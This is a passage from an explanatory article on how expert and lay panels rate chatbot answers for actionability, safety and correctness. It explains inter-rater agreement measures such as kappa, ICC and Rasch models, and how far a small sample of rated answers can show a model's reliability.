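Ispir and colleagues had three dentists rate 132 answers from four chatbots, and first calculated the scores with a fixed number of items. When they applied the standard rules for leaving items out, average actionability fell by about 15 points, to between 74% and 79%. The change in rules had about three times as much effect as the choice of chatbot. The statistically significant differences between the chatbots stayed the same, which gives some reassurance about comparing models within one study. But if two studies use different scoring rules, a score of 75% in one and 60% in the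 other may reflect no difference between the models.

Some of the problem comes from using a scoring tool made for leaflets. A leaflet can include a drawing of a measuring spoon, so it is fair to take off a mark if the designer leaves it out. A chatbot that replies in text will usually lose that mark too, unless the raters decide that a picture wouldn't have helped. But a parent can ask a chatbot how much fluid a 12-kilogram child needs, which isn't possible with a leaflet. Ispir and colleagues acknowledge that they scored fixed pieces of text, not conversations.

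The choice of questions is easier to fix. A panel could decide which questions call for action before it sees any answers, then score actionability only for those. Many real questions don't call for action. In *Security and Privacy Prompts in the Wild*, Kim, Wu and colleagues (2026) studied 450 messages sent to chatbots about digital security. A third were requests for general knowledge, such as what phishing is, and about 12% sought protection against a threat. The team drew 50 messages from each of nine topics, so these are not the shares among all security questions.

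### The reader in the expert's head

None of the five health studies asked patients what they could do with the answers. The raters therefore had to imagine a patient, and experts find it hard to imagine not knowing what they know. A paediatrician who reads "replace fluids" may think of a sachet of rehydration salts, how much to give and how often, but a parent can't get those details from the phrase.

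In *An Actionability Assessment Tool for Explainable AI*, Singh, Miller and colleagues (2024) present a way to assess whether people can act on explanations of automated decisions, such as a loan refusal. They point out that researchers usually rely on their own intuition to judge this. Their tool adapts questions from PEMAT and four other instruments, reworded from the user's point of view. A PEMAT rater decides whether a text identifies an action, whereas Singh and colleagues ask users whether the information lets them identify at least one *feasible* action and whether it is relevant to their personal circumstances. For example, a loan officer can confirm that paying off a credit card would help an applicant, but only the applicant knows whether they have the money to do it.

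The largest comparison of professionals and ordinary users comes from digital security and predates today's chatbots. In *A Comprehensive Quality Evaluation of Security and Privacy Advice on the Web* (Redmiles, Warford and colleagues, 2020), 1,586 members of the US public and 41 security professionals evaluated 374 pieces of advice from websites. The public rated how confident they were that they could follow the advice, and how time-consuming, disruptive and difficult it would be. These four questions cover the reader's means to follow the advice much better than PEMAT-P does. The professionals judged whether each piece of advice would make a typical user safer.

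The professionals considered 89% of the advice effective, and only 49 pieces got the worst possible median rating from users on one or more of the four questions. But those 49 included "use unique passwords", which was one of the professionals' three top priorities. Using a password manager, the usual way to manage many different passwords, was also among the 49.

Users also rated advice on storing data as hard to follow, although the documents containing it were among the easier ones to read. Raters who treat clear writing as a sign that people can act on an answer may therefore misjudge it.

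The two groups' priorities also had little or no correlation, and neither group was good at narrowing the advice down. Professionals placed 118 different pieces of advice among the top five things a user should do, and users placed 146 among their top three. A chatbot that lists 20 sensible precautions can also fail to prioritize them. PEMAT-P requires only "at least one" action, so it doesn't penalize answers for naming too many, whereas the *HelpBench* rubric for security advice gives points for avoiding this.

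The professionals never rated actionability, so this study doesn't directly show that experts misjudge it. To test that, researchers would need to ask both groups the same four questions about the same advice. Redmiles and colleagues found that all four of the users' ratings correlated with whether people reported following the advice, which is a reason to take those ratings seriously. But people's reports of their own security habits aren't always accurate.

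*Designing Staged Evaluation Workflows for LLMs* (Szymanski, Gebreegziabher and colleagues, 2026) examines what experts and lay people pay attention to when judging chatbot answers. The researchers interviewed five dietitians, five people who had received nutrition advice, five maths teachers and five people who had received help with maths. Each participant read three requests to a chatbot and wrote down what a good answer should contain. They then read three models' answers to each request and revised their criteria. The answers date from August 2024 and the models are long out of date, but the study is mainly about the people judging them.

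Before they saw any answers, the dietitians wrote no criteria about whether an answer would be understandable. Afterwards they wrote an average of 4.2 each, more than the lay participants did. Neither the dietitians nor the teachers mentioned layout at first, though both groups of lay participants did. Lay participants also wanted food to fit their budget and maths to be explained in simple steps. One dietitian wanted an answer about Crohn's disease, a chronic inflammation of the gut, to give the daily fluid target in ounces as half of the person's weight in pounds. This is precise and useful to a dietitian, but the patient would have to calculate the amount.

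The experts did consider the reader's circumstances. The dietitians often wanted the chatbot to ask follow-up questions, for example about a person's eating history and preferences. None of the lay participants asked for this before seeing the answers. One dietitian objected to the term "glycemic index", a measure of how quickly a food raises blood sugar. Experts seem able to notice what will confuse a reader when they see a confusing answer, but they don't necessarily think of it in advance. Each group had only five people, so this pattern is plausible but not settled.

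### What lay readers miss

The same study gives a good reason to keep the experts. The dietitians wrote an average of 1.2 criteria about the safety of a diet before reading the answers and 2.0 afterwards, while the lay participants wrote none at either stage. When a model recommended a paleo diet and carb cycling (alternating days of high and low carbohydrate intake) for weight loss, a dietitian added a criterion against both. The lay participants might have noticed the danger if someone had asked them to look for it, but nobody did, and nobody asks a chatbot's ordinary users to look for it either.

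Clear instructions can make a harmful answer harder to spot. Karaoğlan and Karaoğlan drew up the main points of safe advice for each question before the two dentists scored the answers. The dentists classified six of the 160 answers as potentially harmful, although median understandability was 100% for all four services. Someone with clear aligners asked what to do after eating if they couldn't brush their teeth, and Gemini's free version advised brushing within about 30 minutes and then putting the aligners back in. Although this sounds careful and is easy to follow, the dentists were concerned that a person who couldn't brush might leave the aligners out for a long time, which would reduce the hours of treatment. They advised rinsing and putting the aligners back in straight away.

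Another answer told a patient that brushing after eating sweets was exactly the right thing to do. The dentists objected because brushing doesn't fully make up for eating sugar often, and a patient could easily take the reply as permission to keep eating sweets. Karaoğlan and Karaoğlan didn't test whether lay readers would notice these problems, but readers would probably need to know more about orthodontics to do so. The two dentists who rated the answers also wrote the study, so other raters might have judged the answers differently.

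Experts can also misjudge whether advice is harmful. The study by Redmiles and colleagues included the advice to change passwords only if they have been compromised. All the professionals who rated it called it harmful, even though the latest standards from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology supported it. Panel members therefore need to check current guidance when they judge safety, as they do for correctness.

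### Giving each criterion to the right people

If experts are better at spotting danger and lay readers know more about their own lives, the obvious solution is a mixed panel, but it matters who scores what. For example, a paediatrician should rate the amount of salt in a rehydration drink, because a parent has no basis for doing so, while the parent should rate whether the family could measure it, because the paediatrician can only guess whether they own measuring spoons.

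For the dangerous recipe, the paediatricians would check the ingredients and the dose, and whether parents following the listed danger signs would bring a child to hospital early enough. They might also notice a missing step. Parents would read the same answer and explain in their own words what they would do next. They would then rate their confidence and say how long it would take and whether they had what they needed. It makes sense for the experts to go first so they can remove or correct dangerous answers before anyone else reads them.

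Redmiles and colleagues divided the work in much this way, with the public rating actionability and professionals rating effectiveness. Three people from each group rated each piece of advice. Because the team kept the two sets of ratings separate, they show that "use unique passwords" is effective advice that people find hard to follow. A single combined score would have hidden this problem, which writers of security guidance could address by adding instructions or practical help.

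A single score that combines safety and actionability could hide a dangerous answer, just as averaging experts' scores can hide a wrong dose that only one of them noticed. A safer rule is to count an answer's actionability score only if the answer passes the experts' safety check.

Szymanski and colleagues propose a staged process that combines experts, lay users and language models. Experts write detailed criteria before they see any answers, so that a fluent answer can't lower their standards, and return later to look for errors and omissions if the budget allows. Lay users join once there are answers to read, ideally during the usability tests that developers often run anyway. Language models do some routine checks. The team has not yet tried the process in practice or tested whether it produces more reliable scores.

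The choice of lay readers matters as much as the choice of experts. Nine of the ten lay participants in the Szymanski study had a university degree, so they may have found dense or technical answers easier than many patients would. Redmiles and colleagues recruited members of the public to match the US population on age, gender, race, education and income. A small panel can't match the population that closely, but it can include people most likely to struggle, such as those with little schooling or money, or reading in a second language.

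Lay ratings are still predictions of whether people could follow an answer. A parent who reads the answer calmly may feel sure of following it, then misread the quantities at night with a sick child. For this reason, some researchers run trials in which people actually use a chatbot's advice.

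## How far do experts agree, and what does their agreement prove?

An average score can hide serious disagreement, so researchers often report how far their raters agreed as a measure of reliability. They can calculate agreement in several ways, and the same ratings can show excellent agreement by one method and poor agreement by another.

### Why 90% agreement can mean almost nothing

Suppose two experts, Anna and Ben, each pass or fail the 40 answers in the invented example. Both pass 36 of them, and each fails two that the other passes, so they agree on 90% of the answers.

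This sounds good, but each of them passed 38 answers. If they had picked their two failures by drawing lots, they would still have agreed about 90% of the time. Cohen's *kappa* takes account of this by subtracting the agreement that chance would produce:

kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) ÷ (1 − chance agreement)

Chance agreement is how often Anna and Ben would agree if they kept their own pass rates but ignored the answers. If each passed 95% at random, they would both pass an answer 0.95 × 0.95 = 90.25% of the time and both fail it 0.05 × 0.05 = 0.25% of the time, so chance agreement is 90.5%. They actually agreed 90% of the time, so kappa is (0.90 − 0.905) ÷ (1 − 0.905), or about −0.05. A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement and 0 means no more than chance would produce, so Anna and Ben agreed slightly less often than they would by chance.

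Now suppose about half the answers are bad. Anna and Ben both pass 18, both fail 18, and disagree on the other four as before. They still agree on 90%, but each now passes only half the answers, so chance agreement falls to 50% and kappa rises to (0.90 − 0.50) ÷ (1 − 0.50) = 0.80.

| | Mostly good answers | Half good, half bad |
|---|---|---|
| Both experts pass | 36 | 18 |
| Both experts fail | 0 | 18 |
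| Only Anna passes | 2 | 2 |
| Only Ben passes | 2 | 2 |
| Observed agreement | 90% | 90% |
| Chance agreement | 90.5% | 50% |
| Kappa | −0.05 | 0.80 |
| AC1 | 0.89 | 0.80 |

The last row gives Gwet's AC1, an alternative to kappa for people who consider it too harsh when nearly every answer gets the same verdict. With two raters and two possible verdicts, chance agreement under AC1 is twice the pass rate times the fail rate. For the mostly good answers, this is 2 × 0.95 × 0.05, or only 9.5%.

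Gull, Safder and colleagues (2025) report both figures for a real case in *ENGTRACE*. They built 150 templates for generating engineering problems, and three experts from each branch of engineering decided whether to approve that branch's templates. Kappa was 0.589 and AC1 was 0.914. The team attributes the low kappa to the fact that the experts approved nearly every template.

Which figure is more useful depends on what the reader wants to know. Most of the answers were good, and Anna and Ben failed four between them, but never the same one. For judging whether the panel can spot bad answers, the kappa of −0.05 is the better guide, and the AC1 of 0.89 is misleading. Reporting agreement on passes and failures separately is clearer still. Anna and Ben gave 76 passes in total, and the other expert agreed with 72 of them (95%), but with none of the four failures.

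Kappa can also be high when failures are rare, provided that the raters pick the same ones. Yu, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Safety, accuracy, empathy and information quality of six large language models*, had five clinicians judge whether 252 answers about diabetic kidney disease were safe. The majority judged only 30 of them potentially unsafe, yet kappa was 0.854. (This was Fleiss' kappa, a version for more than two raters.)

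With three or more raters, it also matters what a study counts as agreement. In *Artificial Intelligence Can Match Domain Experts in Evidence Extraction and Critical Appraisal* (2026), three experts answered multiple-choice questions about each of 24 research papers on a virus that may cause breast cancer. At least two of the three chose the same option in 310 of 336 cases, or 92%. But Krippendorff's *alpha*, which works with any number of raters and tolerates missing ratings, was only 0.34. The formula is:

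alpha = 1 − (observed disagreement ÷ disagreement expected by chance)

This is partly because a two-to-one majority is easy to reach. If a question has two options, at least two of three people must agree. If it has four, at least two will agree 62.5% of the time even when all three choose at random. The research team considered alpha too sensitive to a single dissenting answer and replaced it with the share of matching pairs, which is easier to interpret but doesn't correct for chance agreement. A figure such as "92% consensus" is therefore hard to interpret without knowing how often all three experts agreed.

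### One expert or the whole panel?

Plain kappa treats a 4 and a 5 as no closer than a 1 and a 5, which makes little sense on a Likert scale. One solution is weighted kappa, which gives partial credit when ratings are close. In the most common version, the penalty grows with the square of the gap, so a two-point difference counts four times as much as a one-point difference.

Another solution is the *intraclass correlation* (ICC), the share of the variation in scores that comes from real differences between the answers. Scores also vary because some experts are stricter than others, because experts take different views of particular answers, and because people are inconsistent. Statisticians measure each source of variation as a variance. For a single expert:

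single-rater ICC = variance between answers ÷ (variance between answers + variance from everything else)

If several experts score each answer and the researchers take the average, some of their individual differences cancel out. With *k* experts, the variance from everything else shrinks to one *k*th of its size, while the variance between answers stays the same. The reliability of the average therefore follows from the single-rater figure, *r*, by the Spearman-Brown formula:

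average ICC = *k* × *r* ÷ (1 + (*k* − 1) × *r*)

In the kidney study, the single-rater ICC for accuracy was 0.647. With five raters, the formula gives 5 × 0.647 ÷ (1 + 4 × 0.647), or 3.235 ÷ 3.588, which is 0.902. Yu and colleagues report the same figure for the average of their five clinicians. The ICC rises because five ratings are averaged, not because the clinicians agree more with each other.

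The single-rater ICC measures how closely individual experts agree and how reliable one expert's score is. The average ICC indicates how far to trust the panel's mean scores, and whether another panel of the same size, drawn from similar experts, would rank the answers similarly.

A panel's average score can be much more reliable than a single expert's score. In *Distinct Profiles of Run-to-Run Score Reliability and Expert-Panel Alignment*, Kiuchi, Fujimoto and colleagues (2026) recruited 15 counselling experts to score 18 simulated sessions in Japanese, in which one language model played the counsellor and another played the client. On four of the five criteria, including empathy and overall quality, the intraclass correlation (ICC) was between 0.20 and 0.26 for a single rater and between 0.79 and 0.84 for the panel average. About three-quarters or more of the variation in an individual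 expert's scores therefore had nothing to do with real differences between the sessions, though a reader who saw only the higher figures would think that the experts largely agreed.

Even the higher figures need a correction. The Spearman-Brown formula turns 0.20 and 0.26 into 0.79 and 0.84 when *k* is 15, the size of the whole panel. But each session received only eight to ten ratings, because the experts took on different workloads. With nine ratings, the formula gives 0.69 and 0.76. Kiuchi and colleagues warn that their average figures do not directly estimate the reliability of the scores they used.

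By the same formula, a more typical panel of three counsellors would have had an average ICC of only 0.43 to 0.51. Reaching 0.80 takes 16 experts if the single-rater ICC is 0.20, but only three if it is 0.647, as in the kidney study.

The two studies prepared their raters very differently, which may explain some of this contrast. For each question, Yu and colleagues listed the essential content and the clinically important errors. Their clinicians had 90 minutes of training and practised on 30 answers to other questions. They discussed a practice answer if they disagreed about its safety or if their scores for its accuracy or empathy differed by two or more points. Kiuchi and colleagues deliberately held no such session because they wanted the judgement of counselling professionals in general. They also point out that coders in earlier studies had trained for about 40 hours and still reached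 only fair agreement on some criteria. The counselling study therefore came closer to measuring how far professionals agree on their own than the kidney study, whose raters worked from common instructions. Counselling may also be harder to judge.

Many papers attach a verbal label to an ICC, such as "poor" below 0.50, "moderate" up to 0.75, "good" up to 0.90 and "excellent" above that. The kidney ratings for accuracy are moderate by one ICC and excellent by another. A label is of little use unless the paper states whether it applies to a single rater or to an average, and how many raters were averaged.

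### Agreement depends on the question

Experts agree almost perfectly if the task leaves them little to decide. Singh, Yogin and colleagues (2026), in *MKA*, tested language models on professional tasks such as reading blueprints and preparing reports from them. Three experts independently checked the work on 50 tasks against a rubric, marking each criterion pass or fail. Pairs of experts agreed 99.8% of the time on average, with a kappa of 0.996. The sample contained many failures, so a high pass rate does not explain the agreement.

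Singh and colleagues expected the three raters to agree, because the criteria are objective checks, such as whether a report gives a particular value within a set tolerance. One expert had already decided what the right value was, and a second had reviewed the task. The raters' agreement shows that people can apply the rubric consistently, but if the value in the rubric were wrong, all three might well have used it anyway.

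Experts agree less when they have more to interpret. In a separate part of their project, Gull and colleagues had 15 engineers label 300 answers from five models, with three engineers reading each answer. Kappa was 0.966 on whether the final answer was right, 0.880 on whether the model had reached the necessary intermediate quantities, and 0.781 on whether each step of the reasoning was sound. A final answer is often a number that a rater can compare with another number, while a reasoning step takes more interpretation because it may be unusual but valid, or slightly wrong in a way that doesn't affect the rest of the solution.

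Some of this disagreement arises because individual experts are inconsistent. The engineers also labelled seven answers a second time without seeing their original labels, and kappa between the two attempts was 0.828. Experts who don't always repeat their own labels can't be expected to agree perfectly with each other. Few panel studies include this check, though it only requires each rater to label a few answers twice.

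Questions of style and tone produce even less agreement. *Developing and evaluating a chatbot to support maternal health care* (Jha, Jain and colleagues, 2026) describes a system for pregnant women in India, many of whom have limited health literacy. Three medical professionals scored 59 of its answers from 1 to 3, though only 18 were read by all three. Weighted kappa averaged 0.45 for correctness, 0.37 for suitability to the local context, and 0.14 for communication, which covered readability, flow and tone. Kappa for correctness ranged from 0.34 to 0.70 depending on which two experts were compared, so replacing one member of a panel this small could noticeably change the result.

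Jha and colleagues attribute the low figure for communication to the subjectivity of tone and clarity. Another explanation is that doctors lack a shared professional standard for what will alarm a worried first-time mother. In either case, if a panel like this one scored two chatbots a few tenths of a point apart on communication, the difference would mean very little.

Agreement also depends on how much the answers differ, even with the same experts and criterion. In *Beyond accuracy* (Zhao, Zhang and Liu, 2026), three specialists in obstetrics and midwifery rated answers from ChatGPT 5.5 and DeepSeek V3 to questions about recovery after childbirth. For standard questions based on guidelines, the ICC for the experts' averaged correctness ratings was 0.435, which corresponds to about 0.20 for one expert by the Spearman-Brown formula. For questions from 120 women who had recently given birth,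 the ICC for the averaged ratings was 0.895.

The experts probably hadn't become much better at judging correctness. On the guideline questions, both models did well and their scores hardly varied, with ChatGPT averaging 4.00 and DeepSeek 3.88. On the women's own questions, ChatGPT averaged 4.75 and DeepSeek 3.35. Zhao and colleagues suggest that the experts struggled to distinguish consistently between answers that were all fairly good.

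The ICC depends on how much the answers differ in quality as well as on how much the experts disagree. Suppose that experts' individual differences add a variance of 0.2 to every score. If the answers' quality has a variance of 0.6, the single-rater ICC is 0.6 ÷ 0.8, or 0.75. If that variance is only 0.05, the ICC falls to 0.05 ÷ 0.25, or 0.20, even though the experts typically disagree by just as much. A low ICC may therefore mean that the raters are unreliable, or that the models are now too similar for this scale to separate them. It helps to report the typical gap between two experts' scores as well, since that gap doesn't depend on the range of quality.

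A high ICC can also make raters look more consistent than they are. The gap between the two models accounts for roughly 70% of the variance in the final correctness scores for the women's questions, so the experts may have agreed mainly that ChatGPT was better, and much less about which of its answers were weak. Calculating the ICC separately for each model would show whether this happened. It would also help detect raters who recognised a model's style and scored it on its reputation.

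Experts sometimes disagree because they have little to judge. The fifth criterion in the counselling study was how well the counsellor responded to a client's arguments against changing. Its single-rater ICC was 0.03, and the ICC for the raters' average score was only 0.30. The experts described the simulated clients as compliant, with little resistance or ambivalence, so they had to score a skill that the counsellor rarely needed to use. More raters would not have solved this problem, though it might have helped to make the clients more argumentative.

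### What physicians disagree about

The largest study of disagreement among expert raters is *Decomposing Physician Disagreement in HealthBench* (Borgohain and Mariathas, 2026), which uses the HealthBench collection of medical conversations with physicians' rubrics. It analysed 60,896 yes-or-no judgements by 186 physicians, each on whether one answer met one criterion. The physicians disagreed on 22.5% of the 29,511 pairs of one answer and one criterion.

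Because 77% of all verdicts were positive, the physicians would agree about 65% of the time by chance. The published figures therefore give a kappa a little under 0.4, which is modest for physicians who only had to say whether a written criterion had been met.

Borgohain and Mariathas used a statistical model to find where the disagreement came from. Differences between physicians, such as some being more lenient, accounted for 2.4% of the variation in verdicts. Differences between criteria accounted for 15.8%, because some criteria are harder to meet. Neither factor explained the remaining 81.8%. The researchers interpret this remainder as noise in the physicians' judgement of particular cases, and conclude that the limit on agreement is "largely structural".

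The residual doesn't support such a strong reading, because the model has no term for the case. Suppose two physicians apply one criterion to 100 answers and agree on every one, judging that 77 meet it and 23 don't. The verdicts vary, but not with the physician or the criterion, so the model would put all the variation in the residual. The 81.8% therefore combines disagreement between physicians with real differences between good and bad answers.

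A rough calculation separates disagreement between physicians from differences between cases. In this dataset, two physicians judging the same case differ about 22% of the time. For yes-or-no verdicts, the variance due to disagreement is half that rate, or 0.11. The total variance is 0.18, so disagreement makes up about 60% of it. The other 40% or so comes from differences between cases, including the 15.8% due to the choice of criterion. Disagreement is still large, but smaller than the residual suggests.

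The finding about leniency is more secure: the physicians mostly disagreed about particular answers, and hardly at all because some were consistently stricter than others. Seven physicians had unusual grading patterns, but removing all their votes reduced the rate of disagreement by only 0.06 percentage points. A second analysis avoids the problem with the residual by looking directly at whether physicians disagreed. The choice of criterion explained only 3.6% to 6.9% of the variation in that analysis, so better wording might resolve some disputes, but probably not most of them.

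The clearest cause of disagreement was missing information or an ambiguous question. Other physicians had already classified many of the conversations by the kind of uncertainty they involved. When important information was missing or the question was ambiguous, the graders disagreed in 28.0% of cases, compared with 13.2% when there was no uncertainty, so the odds of disagreement were about 2.5 times as high. When the uncertainty was purely medical, because doctors do not know the answer, the graders disagreed in 13.4% of cases, practically the same as with no uncertainty.

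This is a little surprising, since doctors might be expected to disagree most where medicine is unsettled. Perhaps they can agree that an answer should admit the uncertainty, and can see whether it does. But if a patient doesn't mention their age or what drugs they take, each grader may imagine a different patient. One physician might picture a healthy 30-year-old and pass the advice, while another pictures an 80-year-old with kidney disease and fails it.

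Panels can fix some of this with little effort by adding the missing details to the question or telling raters what to assume. To test how a model handles a vague question, the rubric can specify that a good answer asks for the details. But the classification explained only about 3% of the variation in whether physicians disagreed, so most disputes would remain.

The data can't show how many of those disputes reflect considered differences of opinion. In 94.1% of cases, only two physicians graded each case, so most disputes were one against one. No physician graded the same case twice, so some of the disagreement may come from individual physicians being inconsistent. Borgohain and Mariathas cite a study in which pathologists re-examined breast biopsies they had diagnosed as atypia, a borderline abnormality, and repeated that diagnosis only 53% of the time.

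### Strict and lenient raters

Rater *severity*, a stable tendency to score lower or higher than colleagues, mattered little in HealthBench but can distort a small panel's average. If one of three experts always gives a point less than the other two, all three rank the answers identically, but the panel's average is a third of a point lower than it would be without that expert's severity.

If one expert is stricter than the others but every expert scores every answer, the models' averages all fall equally and their ranking doesn't change. Absolute scores, such as "4.3 out of 5", do change. When experts divide the answers between them, the ranking can be distorted too, because a model will look worse than it is if the strict expert happens to score more of its answers.

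*Rasch models*, named after the Danish mathematician Georg Rasch, can estimate severity and adjust for it. Sachdeva and Boudol (2026), in *Rating the Raters*, explain a version with several components, which they apply to ratings of hate speech. For a panel that rates chatbot answers, it would look like this:

log-odds of a score over the next score down = quality of the answer − difficulty of the criterion − severity of the rater − threshold for that score

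The log-odds are the natural logarithm of the odds, and all four quantities on the right are on the same scale. Suppose an expert is choosing between a 4 and a 5, and the answer's quality minus difficulty minus the threshold for a 5 comes to 0.5. A lenient expert with a severity of −1 has log-odds of 1.5, so the probability of a 5 is 82%. A strict expert with a severity of +1 has log-odds of −0.5, so the probability is 38% and the same answer will probably get a 4.

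The model estimates these quantities together from all the scores. It can then predict the score an average panel member would have given each answer, even if only some members read it. This works only if the experts' assignments overlap. If Anna reads only ChatGPT's answers and Ben reads only Gemini's, there is no way to tell whether a difference in their scores comes from the raters or the chatbots.

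The thresholds also show whether raters use the scale as intended. Getting a 5 instead of a 4 should require a better answer than getting a 4 instead of a 3. If the estimated thresholds are out of order, at least one score is never the most likely choice, whatever the quality of the answer. The team that built the hate speech dataset found this problem in a five-point question about genocide and reduced the question to two options. The published figures for safety in Li and colleagues' study imply only threes and fours, so a scale like that would also have worked as a two-point scale in practice.

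Raters can agree well and still use a scale badly. When Sachdeva and Boudol used nine language models as raters, the models tended to make the same choices on a question about violence (alpha = 0.758), but the thresholds between the five options were out of order, so the options did not form an orderly scale.

A basic Rasch model gives each rater a single severity across all topics, so it will miss a doctor who is strict about drug doses and relaxed about diet unless the researchers add a term for that. It also can't explain why one person's scores differ. In *Harnessing LLMs for Reliable Academic Supervision*, Raj (2026) had ten people compare two systems that help match students with supervisors. One rater's scores stood apart from the others', which Raj takes as a sign that a practice session would have helped. That may be right, but an outlier can also be the only person who noticed a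 problem, so it is worth asking for their reasons before adjusting their scores.

### When everyone agrees on a mistake

Kappa, alpha, the ICC and Rasch severity compare experts only with one another, not with the facts. For example, three cardiologists who trained before a new guideline halved the dose of a drug might all mark a chatbot's answer wrong because it recommends the new dose. They agree perfectly, and an ICC counts their shared low score as a real difference between this answer and the others, and therefore as evidence of reliability. Adding seven more cardiologists with the same training would push the ICC for the panel's average score closer to 1 without correcting the mistake.

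The Spearman-Brown formula is valid only if experts' errors are independent enough to cancel out, and people who learned from the same textbooks may make the same errors. The professionals who unanimously called sound password advice harmful are an example. Yang and colleagues also found that most health care panels draw all their raters from one specialty. Adding someone from another specialty, such as a pharmacist to a panel of cardiologists, might lower the agreement but make the verdicts more accurate.

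Training and shared reference materials have a similar drawback. The kidney specialists' shared list of essential content probably helped them agree, but an error in that list could have affected all five.

Researchers can test raters' accuracy by planting mistakes. Gull and colleagues added four defective templates to the 30 that each group of engineers reviewed, without revealing which they were. All 15 engineers rejected all four. The engineers also solved a problem from each template by hand before seeing the reference solution, and 459 of the 504 results that could be compared were within 1% of it. These results are much better evidence of the engineers' competence than their kappa, though planted mistakes only test for errors that the researchers thought of. Researchers could test a medical panel in the same way by adding a few answers with a wrong dose or a missing warning.

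The opposite danger is manufactured agreement. A panel that discusses each answer until nobody objects will report complete agreement, whatever its members thought beforehand. Yu and colleagues avoided this by allowing discussion only during practice. The clinicians then scored the real answers alone, and the team locked the scores and left any disagreements in place.

A majority vote can also hide disagreement, since an answer that all five clinicians consider safe gets the same label as one that only three of them do. Borgohain and Mariathas recommend keeping all the verdicts, so that readers can distinguish an answer that every physician rejects from one that a minority would defend. If specialists disagree about osteoporosis drugs because they follow different guidelines, a doctor deciding whether to recommend the chatbot would learn more from that disagreement and the reasons for it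 than from the word "safe".

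## What can a few dozen rated answers show about a model's reliability?

Suppose the three experts in the invented example agree on all 40 answers, judge every one of them rightly, and find 36 correct. The model's score is 90%, but people will ask it thousands of other questions, and a score from 40 answers is only an estimate of how well it will do on those. Another team testing the same model might get a different score for several reasons:

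- It might ask different questions, some of them harder.
- It might recruit stricter or more lenient experts.
- The model might answer the same questions differently, because chatbots choose their words partly at random.

If these influences are independent, their effects on the average score add up roughly as follows:

variance of the average score = (variance between questions ÷ number of questions) + (variance between raters ÷ number of raters) + (variance between repeated answers ÷ total number of answers)

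Recruiting more raters shrinks only the second term. Asking more questions shrinks the first term, and also the third, because every new question brings a new answer. *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking* (2026) recommends a small pilot study that varies each factor to estimate the variances and predict the error of a larger design. The paper is about automated scoring, but the method comes from research on human raters.

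### How far off could 90% be?

Suppose first that the only uncertainty comes from the choice of questions, and that the 40 are a random sample of what people ask. Researchers usually express this uncertainty as a 95% confidence interval. If they repeated the whole test many times, about 95% of the intervals would contain the true rate. The *Wilson interval*, a version designed for percentages, includes every true rate *p* that satisfies this condition:

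distance between *p* and the observed rate ≤ 1.96 × √(*p* × (1 − *p*) ÷ number of questions)

The standard error is the typical gap between a sample's rate and the true rate, and about 95% of samples fall within 1.96 standard errors of the true rate. For 36 correct answers out of 40, the 95% interval runs from 77% to 96%, so the model may get anywhere from one question in 25 to nearly one in four wrong. For 360 correct out of 400, the interval would be 87% to 93%. Ten times as many questions make the estimate only about three times as precise.

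Many papers use a simpler formula that puts the observed rate under the square root instead of *p*. In *Position*, Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025) argue against using it for tests with fewer than a few hundred questions. For 36 out of 40 it gives 81% to 99%, which is too optimistic. For 39 out of 40 the upper limit is 102%, which is impossible. For 40 out of 40 the interval has zero width, which would mean the model never makes a mistake, whereas the Wilson interval is 91% to 100%. In simulations with 100 questions, the simpler formula's "95%" intervals contained the true rate only 92.5% of the time. Bowyer and colleagues recommend the Wilson interval or a Bayesian one, which starts from a range of plausible rates and updates it with the results.

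Neither method can correct for a biased choice of questions, and panels rarely choose at random. Li's team, for example, kept only the questions that all three of its specialists considered relevant. Such choices can affect scores substantially. When Meiklejohn and colleagues tested 18 models on their 450 questions about digital security, the average score was 88% for questions about scams but 77% for questions about reporting or removing online content. A panel that asked only about scams would have overestimated the models' overall performance.

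The panel also learns less from similar questions than from unrelated ones. If ten of the 40 questions are about one drug, a model that is wrong about that drug may fail all ten. Statisticians have a standard correction for such clusters, but Bowyer and colleagues found that it too gives unreliable intervals when the test is small.

### When no dangerous answer turns up

Suppose the experts find no dangerous errors in the 40 answers. If a proportion *p* of the model's answers are dangerous, the chance that all 40 are safe is (1 − *p*)⁴⁰. A model that gives dangerous advice 7.2% of the time, or about once in 14 answers, would therefore still have a 5% chance of passing the test.

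The *rule of three* is a quick way to get nearly the same result. After *n* answers without an error, the true error rate could still be as high as about 3 ÷ *n*, which is 7.5% for 40 answers. Lowering this limit to 1% takes about 300 answers without a dangerous error, and lowering it to 0.1% takes about 3,000.

The rule also helps readers interpret published results. In the geriatrics study, none of the 50 answers was both inaccurate and harmful by the panel's median ratings. The true rate of such answers could still be about 6%, even for questions like those in the study.

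This limit holds only if the experts recognise every dangerous answer. If they miss one in five, the limit for 40 answers rises from about 7% to 9%.

### Would more raters help?

Three experts who each judge 40 answers produce 120 verdicts, but the sample is still only 40 answers. If the experts always agree, the second and third verdicts on an answer add no information about the model. Treating all 120 verdicts as separate observations would wrongly narrow the Wilson interval for a 90% score from 77–96% to 83–94%.

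Lee (2026), in *How Many Human Judgments Are Enough?*, uses a standard formula to correct for related judgements. If ratings of the same answer have a correlation of *r*, then *k* of them are worth this many independent ratings:

*k* ÷ (1 + (*k* − 1) × *r*)

If *r* is 0.647, the single-rater ICC for accuracy in the kidney study, three ratings of an answer provide as much information as 1.3 independent ratings, so 120 ratings provide as much as about 52. Even that estimate is too high, because the same three people score every answer and one expert's leniency can affect all 40. *Improving Reproducibility in Evaluation through Multi-Level Annotator Modeling* (2026) found that accounting for each rater's behaviour across answers made results less statistically significant and increased the number of ratings needed to establish a difference.

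An exam for doctors shows how little an extra rater can add. Hoffman, Swanson and colleagues (2024), in *The reliability of the College of Intensive Care Medicine*, analysed 1,184 scores from an exam for intensive care specialists in Australia and New Zealand. Each candidate assesses two real patients, and a different pair of examiners marks each performance. About 63% of the variation in scores came from the cases, because some patients were harder and candidates did better with some patients than with others. Candidates' general ability accounted for 25%, and how severely examiners marked accounted for 3.5%.

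On a scale from 0 to 1, a score from one patient and one examiner had a reliability of 0.25. A second examiner would raise it to 0.27, while a second patient would raise it to 0.40. Based on the published variances, reliability with one patient could reach only about 0.28, even with an unlimited number of examiners. Reaching 0.80, the usual standard for an important exam, would take 11 patients with two examiners each. The examiners could change their scores after discussing them, so they probably disagreed more than the study shows. But they would have to disagree far more before extra examiners were as useful as extra patients.

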